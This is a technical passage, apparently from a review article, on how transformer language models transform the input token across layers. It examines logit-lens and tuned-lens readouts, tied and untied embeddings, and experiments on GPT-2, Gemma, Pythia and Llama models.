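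The post's strongest evidence that GPT-2 discards the input token is a plot of D(final‖layer), the KL divergence of each layer's readout from the final output. The plot's lowest row is the embedding. The divergence falls abruptly after the first layer and then declines smoothly. By this measure, the readout after one layer is closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input.

This surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected the lower layers to look like the input and the upper ones like the output, with a gradual change in between. The post tentatively explains the result by the one-token offset in decoder training. The model has a fixed number of layers, so the longer a vector keeps looking like token i, the fewer layers remain to turn it into token i+1. GPT-2 might therefore convert its input into a prediction immediately and use the remaining layers to refine it.

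One reader found the jump unsurprising, because the embedding contains information about a single word, while the first layer can draw on hundreds of words of context. That would explain why the prediction improves so much, but not why the input token stops being the top readout.

### The addendum

An addendum to the post, written after readers questioned its use of KL divergence, weakens the claim that GPT-2 discards its input. KL divergence is not a distance, because it depends on the order of the two distributions and does not obey the triangle inequality. It therefore does not place the layers along a path on which one could measure a jump.

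The direction of the divergence matters a great deal here. GPT-2 uses one table for both embedding and unembedding, so before the first layer the lens gives the input token nearly all of the probability. That leaves almost none for any other token the final output favours, and D(final‖layer) penalizes this heavily.

Suppose that the final output at the token "in" gives "Hawaii" a probability of one half, and that the readout before the first layer gives it one in a trillion. "Hawaii" alone then adds 0.5 · log₂(0.5/10⁻¹²), or about 19 bits, to the divergence. If the first layer raises its probability to one in ten thousand, this contribution falls to about 6 bits. The new readout could still give "in" 90% of the probability, even though the drop in divergence makes it look much closer to the output.

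To see what happens to the input token, one can instead measure D(input‖layer). Because the input distribution puts almost all its probability on one token, this is close to −log Q(input token), where Q is the layer's readout. In the example it would be only about 0.15 bits. In GPT-2 this measure also jumps after the first layer, so the input token loses most of its probability there. But the jump is far smaller than in the original plot. The values stay below 30, the top of the colour scale, whereas those of D(final‖layer) went well beyond it.

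The ranks also suggest that the vector keeps some information about the input. After the first layer, the input token often ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. A token at rank 500 would never appear in the grid, but it still scores higher than 99% of the vocabulary.

Such a rank is weak evidence when the token is common, because a comma or "the" is a plausible next token almost anywhere and may rank high for that reason alone. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick found a related problem when comparing vectors inside the smallest GPT-2 with its vocabulary. The closest matches were often very frequent or very rare tokens, whatever the vector seemed to be for, and McCormick hid them from the results.

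For a better test, nostalgebraist uses a rarer word in two parallel sentences. Both contain the phrase "when people say plasma", and the first adds that they mean a state of matter. At the second "say", GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma", but the word ranks far from the top in the lens until the last few layers. Since the vector at that position did not begin as "plasma", the model must have obtained the word from its first occurrence through attention. In the addendum, nostalgebraist therefore checks the column above the first "plasma", where the word remains very well preserved by both rank and KL divergence. The evidence from GPT-2 thus shows that the input token quickly stops being the top readout, but the model may still keep enough of it for later positions to copy.

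*interpreting GPT* speculates that early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens because later positions couldn't easily guess them. But "G" and "PT" are not especially well preserved where "GPT" first appears in the abstract, and the passage's first three commas have very different ranks across the layers. The commas are all the same token, so context must matter as well as rarity.

### The case for stepwise refinement

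The lens is not the only evidence that layers gradually improve a prediction. In an appendix, Belrose and colleagues compare the updates with the direction in which the loss falls. Let ℒ(h) be the loss that results from applying the model's final classifier to a hidden state h. As long as the updates are small,

ℒ(h(L)) ≈ ℒ(h(l)) + Σ F(h(j)) · ∂ℒ/∂h(j), summed over the layers from l up to the last.

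The gradient ∂ℒ/∂h(j) points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If an update points away from the gradient, their dot product is negative and the update lowers the loss. If a model refines its prediction at every layer, each layer's update should therefore have a negative cosine with the gradient.

In Pythia 6.9B, an open decoder with 32 layers, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time at every layer, measured on about 16 million tokens of text. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, but random vectors of the same length are almost exactly perpendicular. Each vector had more than 8 million numbers because it covered all positions of a text at once. Among 250 random vectors, only 5% of the cosines were below −0.0006, compared with virtually all of the measured ones.

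This is good evidence that Pythia's layers tend to move the vector towards a better prediction, but much weaker evidence that they do nothing else. If the cosine is at most 0.05 in absolute value, the component along the gradient accounts for at most 0.05², or 0.25%, of the update's squared length. The rest could serve many other purposes, including preserving the input token for later positions.

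Belrose and colleagues also removed the layers of the same model one at a time, so that the vector passed through unchanged. Removing any layer except the first made the predictions only slightly worse, as one would expect if neighbouring layers make similar small improvements to the same vector. Removing the first layer made them much worse. This fits the jump in GPT-2, but both results have at least two explanations. The first layer might replace the input token with a prediction, or it might complete the embedding by converting the raw table entry into a form that later layers can use. Removing it would harm the predictions in either case.

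Evidence from other models also points to refinement. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how much each layer affects later ones in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, and found weaker effects in the second half of the network than in the first. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of those early guesses changed by the last layer.

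These early guesses may partly come from the lens. A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so when a hidden state contains little information about the next token, the lens does best by favouring tokens that are frequent everywhere. Gupta and colleagues give the same reason for the guesses but attribute them to the model, arguing that frequent tokens are the safest choice when little context is available in the early layers. It is hard to distinguish these two explanations from a readout alone.

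They also ran an experiment that does not depend on a lens. They gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with the options A to D and replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a task in which the model had to label a text as positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the letters when they replaced the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did so in a later layer. So either the early hidden state did not yet commit the model to an answer, or later layers could still override it. Both possibilities fit a prediction that forms over many layers better than one that is largely in place after the first.

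### Models on which the lens gives a different answer

On other models, the lens often gives neither the early guesses nor the smooth approach to the output that it gives on GPT-2. GPT-Neo is a family of open decoders modelled on GPT-3. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, as Belrose and colleagues show, the lens produces no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to fix this by keeping the last layer's update instead of setting it to zero:

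Norm[h(l) + F_last(h(l))] · U,

where F_last is the update that the last layer computes when it receives h(l) directly. This helps if the last layer translates the vector into the code that the unembedding matrix needs, but it only partly succeeded.

On BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, two other open decoders, the top readout is often the input token in more than half of the layers. BLOOM's readouts give the input token a very high probability at many positions. If the GPT-2 grid is evidence that a model soon replaces its input with a prediction, these grids should count as evidence that other models don't.

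Belrose and colleagues treat the result as a defect of the lens because they want to know what the model is about to predict. They attribute the failures to systematic bias in the readouts and to changes in how successive layers encode information. But the result is also evidence about token identity. An unembedding matrix has no built-in tendency to return the input token from a vector that no longer encodes it, and a model's final prediction rarely repeats the current token. The token's high score is therefore most likely due to information about it that remains in the hidden state.

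The same happens in a more recent model, Gemma-2-2B, a small open decoder that Google released in 2024. Lys and colleagues applied the lens to it on a Wikipedia article about the Fourier transform. In layers 0 to 6, the readouts mostly match the input. In the middle layers, many are fragments unrelated to the text, such as "AnchorStyles" and "BoxDecoration". From about layer 21, the readouts are guesses at the next word. At the token "chord", for example, the lens returns "chord" up to layer 9, then "chords" and "itself", and from layer 18 the correct next word, "into".

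To check this on more text, they counted how often the input token and the true next token were among the top five readouts, over 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia. The next token became the more frequent of the two at around layer 17 of 26. In Gemma-2-2B, then, the unembedding matrix can decode the input token well beyond the first layer, and the middle layers resemble neither the input nor the output.

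### Tied and untied embedding matrices

Whether the logit lens can show the input token depends on how the model's embedding and unembedding matrices are related. When they are tied, as in the model with no layers, the input token usually gets the highest score before the first layer. The lens can still show it after later layers if they leave the embedding largely intact.

This no longer works when the input and output tables are separate. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input vector with its output vector in models that do not tie them. The average cosine was 0.012 in a version of OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so the two vectors are nearly perpendicular on average. If the embedding of "in" passed through such a model unchanged, the unembedding matrix would give "in" no special advantage.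 Even with the best linear map fitted from one table to the other, the average cosine in OLMo-1B was only 0.574.

The unembedding matrix is therefore the wrong matrix to use for finding an input token in an untied model. A token's absence from the grid is no evidence that it is gone from the hidden state, because the token would be absent even if its embedding were intact. Checking for it would require comparing the hidden state with the embedding matrix or training a probe. McCormick was unsure whether vocabulary comparisons could work at all on untied models.

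| Embedding and unembedding | Examples | What the logit lens can show |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Gemma, Llama 3.2, SmolLM2, Phi-4-mini, Qwen3 up to 4B | the input token or a prediction |
| Untied | Pythia, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and 3, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 from 8B | mainly a prediction |

Lopardo and colleagues, McCormick, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) all list which models tie their input and output embedding tables. Tying saves a large share of the parameters in a small model but only a small share in a large one, which is one reason large models tend not to do it. Researchers who apply the logit lens to a large current model are therefore likely to be using an output table that does not match the input embeddings.

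Untied matrices also make early guesses harder to interpret, because the unembedding can map a token's unchanged embedding directly to a likely next token. If the lens ranks "Obama" above "Barack" at layer 2, an early layer may have computed that prediction, or the lens may be decoding an intact embedding of "Barack".

nostalgebraist considered a related possibility for GPT-2, in which the model would keep "plasma" in the form "the kind of word that comes after *plasma*". The post doubts this for two reasons. GPT-2's layers do not share weights, so each would have to learn the relationship between a token and its likely successors separately. The earliest readouts should also look like guesses made without context, and many are instead odd words such as "Garland". The objection about separate layers has less force for untied models, where the two tables already contain the relationship between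 a token and its successors.

Training shapes even a tied table mostly for prediction, so the table is not neutral between input and output. Lopardo and colleagues compared the shared table of one OLMo-1B model with the separate tables of another. After linear alignment, the shared table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied output table and 0.525 with the untied input table. During the first 1,000 training steps of a tied model, about 70% of the gradient signal reaching the table came from its role in the output.

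They then trained another tied model with the gradients from the input side multiplied by five. The table's similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222 after 10,000 steps, and its similarity to the output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. These changes are in the expected direction but small, and they come from one training run per setting. If the first layer of a tied model receives vectors better suited to scoring predictions than to further computation, it may have to alter them considerably. This could partly explain the abrupt change after GPT-2's first layer, though nobody has tested this on GPT-2.

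Tying doesn't explain all the differences between models. GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B and Gemma-2-2B all have tied embeddings, yet the lens shows guesses at the next token in GPT-2's early layers, almost nothing in GPT-Neo-2.7B until the late layers, and the input token in Gemma-2-2B. Tying lets the lens find the input token, but whether the token stays readable depends on what the layers do to it.

### Results on newer models

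Most recent uses of the lens measure when the final prediction appears, not when the input token stops being readable. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested two models that accept speech, Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. It counted a layer as correct if the model's final top prediction was among that layer's top three. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this happened 40% of the time in the middle layers, and the rate climbed steadily towards 100% from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it never happened before layer 19, and the rate rose sharply at layer 21.

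So GPT-2's smooth approach to the output is not universal either. Before layer 19, Kimi-Audio's hidden states might contain a prediction that the unembedding matrix can't decode, or they might not contain one yet. In either case, the grid doesn't support the idea that the model immediately turns its input into a readable prediction.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* describes a division of the network into four phases, based on earlier work on several model families. The first layers join word pieces into larger units, and the next ones build up features of the text. Later layers then combine these features into candidates for the next token, and the last layers suppress whatever is irrelevant to the choice. A late prediction would fit this division, in which the model works on the input for a good part of its depth before it starts to predict.

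Researchers trust the logit lens least in the early layers, where the two views disagree most. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between writing systems, notes that models aren't trained to make their intermediate hidden states readable by the final unembedding matrix, so early readouts can be poorly calibrated. It therefore limits its analysis to the last ten layers, and treats the readouts as evidence of what can be decoded from the hidden states, not of what causes the output.

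Some recent results fit the prediction view well. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies the lens to a model that can listen and speak at the same time. While the model is listening, the readouts from its middle layers often predict the user's next word. Above "their", they include "own" and "pro", and the user's next word is "pros". Above "and", they include "con" and "cons", and the user goes on to say "cons". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The model's own output at that moment belongs to its side of the conversation, so the hidden state above a word can apparently contain a prediction that the last layer never produces, rather than just an early version of the final output.

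## The view that the change is gradual and varies with model, training and token

In early layers, the logit lens shows guesses at the next word for GPT-2 but the input token for Gemma-2-2B, so neither of the first two views fits every decoder. A third view is that the representation shifts away from the input token gradually, at a rate that depends on the model, its training objective and the token. The clearest evidence about the objective comes from an experiment that kept almost everything else the same.

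### One architecture trained on three tasks

Voita and colleagues trained three copies of a six-layer transformer, with vectors of 512 numbers, each on a different task. One served as the encoder of a translation system, another learned to predict the next token, and the third learned to restore masked tokens, as BERT does. All three started from the same random parameters and read the same kind of English sentences. Changing the task altered the hidden states far more than changing the starting parameters did, and this held for training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs.

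To find out how much a hidden state reveals about its input token, they collected 5 million states per layer above the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped similar vectors into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the *mutual information* between the token T and the cluster C:

I(T;C) = Σ p(t,c) · log₂[p(t,c) / (p(t)·p(c))], summed over all tokens t and clusters c.

This is the number of bits of information that knowing the cluster provides about the token. If all 1,000 tokens were equally common, identifying one would take about 10 bits. If each cluster contained two of them in equal proportion, knowing the cluster would provide about 9 of those bits.

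In a second test, which used no clusters, they took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, such as "was", and added 9,000 occurrences of the words closest to it in the embedding table, such as "is", "are" and "were". For each hidden state at an occurrence of "was", they measured what share of its nearest neighbours in the same layer also came from occurrences of "was". By chance, the share would be about 10%. They tested position similarly, by checking whether a state's five nearest neighbours came from similar places in their sentences.

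| Training task | Identity of the input token | Position in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | declines slightly | still visible in the last layer |
| Next-token prediction | declines steadily and much more sharply | fades |
| Masked-token prediction | declines, then recovers in the top two layers | fades |

Both tests of identity gave nearly the same curves. Voita and colleagues explain the translation result by saying that the decoder requires exact information about which words to translate. In the next-token model, information about the preceding token also faded while information about the following one grew.

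The masked model probably recovers information about the input token by predicting that token. The test used ordinary text with nothing masked, so the token the model had learned to predict at each position was the input token itself. Voita and colleagues suggest that the extra information came from the surrounding words, and another of their measurements supports this. They replaced some input tokens with random ones and looked only at those positions. Suppose that "table" replaces "Hawaii" in "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii". From layer to layer, the vector at that position carries less and less information about "table" and more and more about "Hawaii". With ordinary text, the same process would lead back to the input token.

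Brunner and colleagues found no such recovery in BERT when they matched its last-layer states against the input vectors. But Voita and colleagues used a different test. They compared states within one layer, so a token could count as preserved even if the layer encoded it in a completely new way.

Their tests also respond mainly to the largest components of the vector. If a token's identity shrinks to a small component, the clusters and neighbours will no longer reflect it, though a trained linear map might still recover it, as one did for 93% of tokens in BERT. The curves therefore show how prominent the token's identity is at each layer, not whether it is still present.

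### The depth of the shift in larger decoders

For pretrained decoders, the most direct measurement of the shift comes from Lys and colleagues. Their count of top-five readouts put the crossover in Gemma-2-2B at around layer 17 of 26. Because such a count hides gradual movement, they also measured the cosine between each hidden state and the embeddings of the input token and the true next token. A further measure places the state on the line between those two embeddings. One can write it as

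p = (h − x(in)) · (x(next) − x(in)) / ‖x(next) − x(in)‖²,

where h is the hidden state and x(in) and x(next) are the two embeddings. The value is 0 at the input token and 1 at the next token.

These measures again placed Gemma's shift at around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B went through a similar shift at other depths. A projection of one half can mean two things. The state may be an equal blend of both tokens, or it may be unrelated to either, since a vector perpendicular to two embeddings of equal length also scores one half. Gemma's middle layers, with their unrelated readouts, could easily be the second case, and only the separate cosines can distinguish these cases. The Mistral-7B result is also harder to interpret because the model has separate embedding and unembedding tables, and Lys and colleagues do not specify which one they used for the comparison.

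Tokens in the same sentence also shifted at different depths. In the article about the Fourier transform, the readout above "musical" stayed "musical" up to layer 20, while the readout above "into" was unstable in the first seven layers. Lys and colleagues conclude that no single layer marks the change. An average over many tokens would look gradual even if each token changed abruptly at a different depth, so the smooth curves alone don't show that individual tokens change gradually.

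Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, approach the depth question from the side of the prediction. They studied eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they trained a lens of the same form as the tuned lens:

corrected state = (I + A)·h + b.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the state as it is, and A and b are the learned correction. Lombardo and colleagues focused more on A than on the readouts. They used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions in the hidden state by how strongly A acts on them. The top-ranked directions indicate where the lens gets information about the prediction. They then compared the top-ranked directions in neighbouring layers by the mean cosine of the angles between the two sets, which is 1 if the sets span the same space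 and 0 if they are perpendicular.

In all eight models, this similarity rose over the first layers, stayed roughly level and fell towards the end. Lombardo and colleagues placed a boundary at each bend and named the resulting phases.

| Phase | Average share of the layers | Trained lens ranks the final prediction first | Logit lens ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding Multiplexing | 20% | rises to about 35% of positions | about 1% |
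| Hoisting Overriding | 59% | rises to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Focal Convergence | 21% | continues to rise | 30–50% |

On their interpretation, the first phase writes several candidates for the next token into the residual stream, the second raises one above the others, and the third converts it into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode. The extra layers in deeper models mainly lengthen the middle phase. This phase grew by about 0.89 layers for each layer added in the Qwen2.5 family and by 0.62 in OLMo2, while the other phases hardly grew. The same layer number can therefore fall in different phases in shallow and deep models.

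In layer 1, the trained lens already ranks the final prediction first at about 20% of positions by one figure from Lombardo and colleagues, and at 28–33% by another. As with the logit lens on untied models, these early predictions are not evidence that information about the input token is gone.

Lombardo and colleagues didn't track the input token directly, but their measurements of the updates are more relevant to it. Each layer's update is nearly perpendicular to the vector already in the stream. It therefore mostly adds new content and cancels little of the old vector as a whole, though it could still cancel a small part, such as the embedding. A perpendicular update also dilutes the old vector. If the two are equally long, everything from earlier layers makes up only half of the new vector's squared length. The updates grow up to ten times longer in the last phase, so this dilution should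 be strongest there. The researchers acknowledge that their account is correlational, because they did not intervene on the hidden states.

### Weakening the input token and supplying it again

Lys and colleagues did intervene, although on the architecture. If the residual connection carries the input token further than is useful, weakening the connection should improve predictions. They trained GPT-2-style models with 150 million parameters and 12 layers on 10 billion tokens, and changed the update to

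h(l+1) = α·h(l) + F(h(l)),

with α below 1. Setting α to zero removed the connection altogether and made training worse, so they only attenuated it. They tried this at each layer in turn, and separately let the model learn at which layer to do so.

Attenuating only the first layer reduced validation loss most, followed by attenuating only the last. The learned version gradually concentrated on the last layer. On four text benchmarks, it scored 0.29 to 0.76 points above the unmodified model, whereas a fixed choice of layer gained 0.10 to 0.39. These gains are small, and Lys and colleagues report no error bars. They also conclude that fixed attenuation helps when applied late, which is hard to reconcile with their result for the first layer.

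It is also unclear whether the gains come from suppressing the input token. At the last layer, α shrinks everything in the stream, including the prediction that earlier layers built up. At the first layer, the stream contains only the embeddings, so α reduces the input token directly. But the blocks there still read a normalized copy of the embedding and can write the token back in another form. An improvement at that layer might mean that the model works better with a re-encoded token than with the original embedding.

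In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues at Apple (2026) start from nearly the opposite diagnosis. They argue that a standard decoder loses track of its input tokens because it uses each token's ID only once, to look up the embedding. The problem should be worst for rare tokens, because their embeddings receive little training. A token that occurs once in every 120 million tokens of text appears only about 1,660 times in 200 billion training tokens.

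Their evidence for the loss comes from sentences that differ in one token, such as "their" and "there", "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", or two years in the 1840s. In a standard model with 1 billion parameters, the hidden states above the two tokens stayed very close in most layers and moved apart only near the end. Jaiswal and colleagues show that an MLP block has trouble separating such states. Suppose that the states are a distance δ apart and that the block magnifies distances by at most a factor L. If the task requires outputs a distance C apart, at least one output must miss its target by

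(C − L·δ)/2

or more, whenever this number is positive. With δ = 0.1, L = 5 and C = 2, the error is at least 0.75.

They also claim that once the middle layers erase the difference between two tokens, no later layer can recover it. Their measurements contradict this for the pairs they tested. The text before the two tokens is identical, and a position in a decoder cannot use information from later positions, so the gap that opens near the final layer must come from a difference that the states kept throughout. Some of the apparent closeness may also be due to scale, because they measured raw distances, which von Strauss found to grow mainly with the length of the vectors.

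TIDE, which stands for Token Identity Delivered Everywhere, adds information about the input token v at every layer:

h(l+1) = h′ + MLP(h′) + Σ a(k) · M(k,v), summed over K extra tables.

Here h′ is the hidden state after attention, and M(k,v) is the normalized row for v in the k-th extra table. All layers share the tables, but each layer has its own small router, which computes the weights a(k) from the hidden state. The router can also put weight on an empty table, which adds nothing.

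With eight tables, the 1-billion-parameter model improved on every group of tokens after 200 billion training tokens. The loss fell by 0.704 nats for the rarest tenth of the vocabulary and by 0.068 nats for the most common tenth. The model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, and to 63.7% with 24 tables. The average for a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 67.2% to 68.3%.

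Some of this may be due to the larger number of parameters. Eight tables of 128,256 rows and 2,048 columns each contain 2.1 billion numbers, about twice the nominal size of the original model. Each token uses only its own rows, so the extra computation is small, but the model can store much more about each token. A fairer test of repeated injection would compare TIDE with a model that receives the same tables only at the input.

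Jaiswal and colleagues also switched off the injection in a trained model, one layer at a time. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose more than tenfold at the first layer (layer 0), by 8.1% to 12.9% at layer 1, and by less than about 2% at each layer from 4 to 12. The increase was larger again at layer 13. They infer that the information added early on persists for several layers and that later computation eventually uses it up, which would explain why a new injection becomes useful. Switching off one injection at a time cannot confirm this, because the injections at neighbouring layers may compensate.

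The results of the two interventions are compatible, although the explanations behind them are in tension. Fixed attenuation treats all tokens alike, whereas TIDE can vary how much it adds for each token. In TIDE's last layer, the empty table received 89% of the weight for the most common tenth of tokens and 53% for the rarest. Most positions in a text hold common tokens, so adding little about them in a late layer is consistent with the finding that a weaker residual connection can help in late layers. The cosine between the original embedding table and the extra ones was at most 0.35 on average, so TIDE mostly gives the model additional information about the token rather than restoring the old embedding.

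The cause is still disputed. Lys and colleagues think the input token lasts too long and causes interference, while Jaiswal and colleagues think it is useful information that fades too soon. Each group could be right about different tokens. One could test this by training models of equal size with each change alone, with both and with neither, and comparing their losses separately for common and rare tokens.

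### Rare and common tokens

Voita and colleagues had already found differences between common and rare tokens in their small models. They measured how much the states for a group of tokens changed from one layer to the next, using a form of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores any change that a linear map could undo. In the translation and next-token models, common tokens changed more than rare ones, although the difference shrank towards the top of the next-token model. In the masked model, rare tokens changed more in the upper layers, where the model recreated the tokens.

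They also measured the influence of a token by preventing other positions from attending to it in one layer and recording how the vectors at those positions changed. Rare tokens generally had more influence. So in "Barack Obama was born in", "Barack" should keep its state longer than "in" and affect the other positions more. The contrast between "musical" and "into" in Gemma-2-2B is consistent with this, though it comes from a single passage.

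The strength of this effect depends on training. When Voita and colleagues retrained the translation and next-token models, replacing each input token with a random one 10% of the time, rare tokens no longer had an extreme influence. They suggest that a model learns to rely less on a single rare token when that token may be wrong.

Replacing tokens at test time is another way to follow them through the layers. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) took a BERT model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, replaced one token with its nearest neighbour in the embedding table, and measured how far the model's vectors moved. Replacing rare words produced larger shifts at the embedding. This difference exists before the first layer, so it doesn't show that the layers preserve rare words better. Conti and colleagues think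 the shifts are larger because rare words have fewer close substitutes.

For 500 reviews, Conti and colleagues then followed the five replacements with the smallest initial shifts through all 12 layers. The distance between the original and altered hidden states grew with depth, except at the last layer. They take this as a sign that information from different tokens becomes increasingly mixed, and recommend using the early layers for explanations. But the growing distance only shows that a small change in the input has larger effects in later layers, which would also happen in a model that preserved every token perfectly while amplifying small differences.

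Their readout of one word, "ashamed", is more informative about identity. They listed the entries in the embedding table closest to it at each layer. The word itself ranked first up to layer 9, with "embarrassed" and "shame" near the top. At layer 10 it fell to second, behind a marker that separates sentences. At layer 11 it was no longer in the top five, and the list at layer 12 included "2005" and "courses".

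In the last layer, unrelated words such as "scenery" and "planned" appeared at many positions in the review. Conti and colleagues attribute this to classification training, which adapts the last layer to the new task. In the film-review model, then, classification training affected how readable a token was, separately from the original objective, though this is only one model.

### The last piece of a longer word

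A token's position within a word or name also matters. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into "Hawai" and "i", and "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The last piece is of little use by itself. In a decoder, it is also the first position where the whole word is available, because earlier positions cannot attend to later ones. The computation at "Space", for example, cannot depend on whether the next word is "Needle" or "Jam".

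Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, examined what happens to the pieces. They trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have 32 layers each, using 428,000 tokens of varied text. Each layer had five separate probes, one each for the current token, the next token and the three previous tokens. Each probe predicted its token from a single hidden state, choosing from the model's entire vocabulary.

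Feucht and colleagues first tested the probes on short factual prompts about subjects such as the Space Needle. They kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of the subject's name, the probes' accuracy for both the current token and the preceding ones fell sharply in the early layers. Other tokens, including earlier ones in the same name, showed no such drop. They found the same pattern for named entities in Wikipedia articles. They also found it for words that span several tokens, in a test with more than 80,000 examples from Llama-2-7b. They checked whether an imbalance in the probes' training data explained the drop, and concluded that it didn't seem to.

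They call this effect *erasure*, and suspect that it occurs when the model combines the pieces into a unit of meaning. To test whether it could reveal which units a model uses, they turned it into a score. For the token at offset i from position t, the drop in the probe's probability is

δ(t,i) = P₁(token at t+i) − P₉(token at t+i),

where the subscripts stand for layers 1 and 9. The score for a sequence adds up the drop for its last token and the drops for tokens one and two places before each position. Drops for tokens outside the sequence count negatively, and the total is divided by 1 + 2n for a sequence of n tokens.

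"Hawaii" can be split into the tokens "Hawai" and "i". If the probes' probability at "i" falls by 0.9 for "i" and by 0.8 for "Hawai", and the three drops for tokens before the word are 0.1 each, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 − 0.3)/5 = 0.28. A procedure that divides a text into high-scoring sequences should therefore tend to keep the two pieces together.

In 500 Wikipedia articles, the procedure found less than 2% of the multi-token words for either Llama-2-7b or Llama-3-8b. It produced about 1,800 recurring sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or named entities, and about 900 for Llama-3-8b, of which only 5% were. Some of the others may be real units too, such as "gold medalists" or "thank you for your understanding". Llama-3-8b also has a vocabulary four times larger, so it splits fewer words into multiple tokens. Erasure is therefore a clear pattern on average but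 a poor detector of individual words, and Feucht and colleagues tested it only on these two Llama models.

The name "erasure" is also stronger than linear probes can justify. The injectivity theorem implies that some trace of "i" should remain in the later layers at its position. The drop in accuracy shows only that the probes can no longer read the token in the form that works at other positions.

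*From Tokens to Words* (2024) looks for what replaces the information that *Token Erasure* shows disappearing at the end of a word. Its experiments split words that are normally a single token into two to five pieces at random, so that "cats" might end in "ts". The model received the pieces after the 100 preceding tokens of the original text. If the model reassembles the word, the hidden state at "ts" should come to resemble that of the token "cats". The rate at which the whole word could be retrieved from this state rose after layer 4, peaked at layers 16 and 17, and then fell. Misspelt words gave a similar curve, with the correctly spelt word retrieved from the hidden state at the last piece.

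This tests whether the whole word appears, not whether the piece disappears, so it doesn't replicate the probe experiment. The timing fits, though, since the drop that Feucht and colleagues measured happens within the first nine layers. It also raises the possibility that the vector above "ts" stops resembling its own token because it has come to represent "cats", well before it yields a readable prediction of the next word. A simple contrast between input token and next token leaves out this possibility.

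## Whether an unreadable layer has lost the token or stored it in another form: the tuned lens

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens returns nothing interpretable before layer 21. The model still predicts text well, so its first 20 layers must compute something useful that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode. Unreadable layers like these may have lost the input token, or they may encode it in a form that the logit lens misses.

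Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens*, which adds a learned correction to the logit lens at every layer. With it, the early layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B yield plausible guesses at the next token, so at least some of what looked like noise was information in another form. But the lens is trained only to match the model's output, so it provides much better evidence about predictions than about input tokens.

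### Bias

The correction addresses two faults of the logit lens. The simpler one is bias, a difference between two averages taken over the same large body of text. For each vocabulary item v, q(v) is the average probability that the logit lens gives at one layer, and p(v) is the average probability in the model's final output. The two could match even if an early hidden state contains little information about the context, just as someone who hasn't read a text can still guess that "the" is more common in it than "aardvark".

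Belrose and colleagues measure the mismatch as

bias = D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v)/q(v)), summed over all vocabulary items v.

In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens has a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives the tokens that the model favours about one sixteenth of their proper average probability (taking the geometric mean), and at 5 bits about one thirty-second. The final output of Pythia 160M has a bias of only 0.0068 bits relative to that of Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger. The small model predicts worse but gets the overall token frequencies nearly right, so a lack of information is not enough to explain a bias of 4 bits.

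Bias also makes it hard to interpret how the readouts change across layers. If the lens gives "Hawaii" too low a probability at layer 10 in every text, part of the token's rise in later layers is this error disappearing, rather than the model accumulating evidence for it. Belrose and colleagues compare the biased readouts to beliefs that change in a predictable direction, which a gambler could exploit by betting against them.

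The likely cause is that the logit lens sets all later updates to zero. If those updates are far from zero on average, the model may rely on them as a constant, and leaving them out gives the final normalization and the unembedding matrix a vector unlike any they normally receive. The first correction replaces the zero with a learned vector b:

LogitLens(h + b).

The same b applies at every position and in every text, so it can't contain information about a particular input.

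### Representational drift

A constant doesn't help if the layers use different directions for the same information. Belrose and colleagues call this *representational drift* and look for it in the covariance matrix of each layer's hidden states, which records how much each number in the vector varies and which numbers vary together. They compare the matrices S and T of two layers with a form of cosine similarity:

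similarity = Σ S(i,j) · T(i,j) / (‖S‖ · ‖T‖), summed over all entries,

where ‖S‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

In Pythia 12B, two dimensions that first appear at layer 4 vary so much that they dominate comparisons between layers. Without them, layers become smoothly less similar the further apart they are. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it. Since the unembedding matrix was trained to decode the last layer, it may decode all the others incorrectly.

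To correct for drift, the lens multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix A before adding b:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b).

Belrose and colleagues call each pair of A and b a *translator*, because it translates one layer's code into the code that the unembedding matrix can decode.

### Training and results

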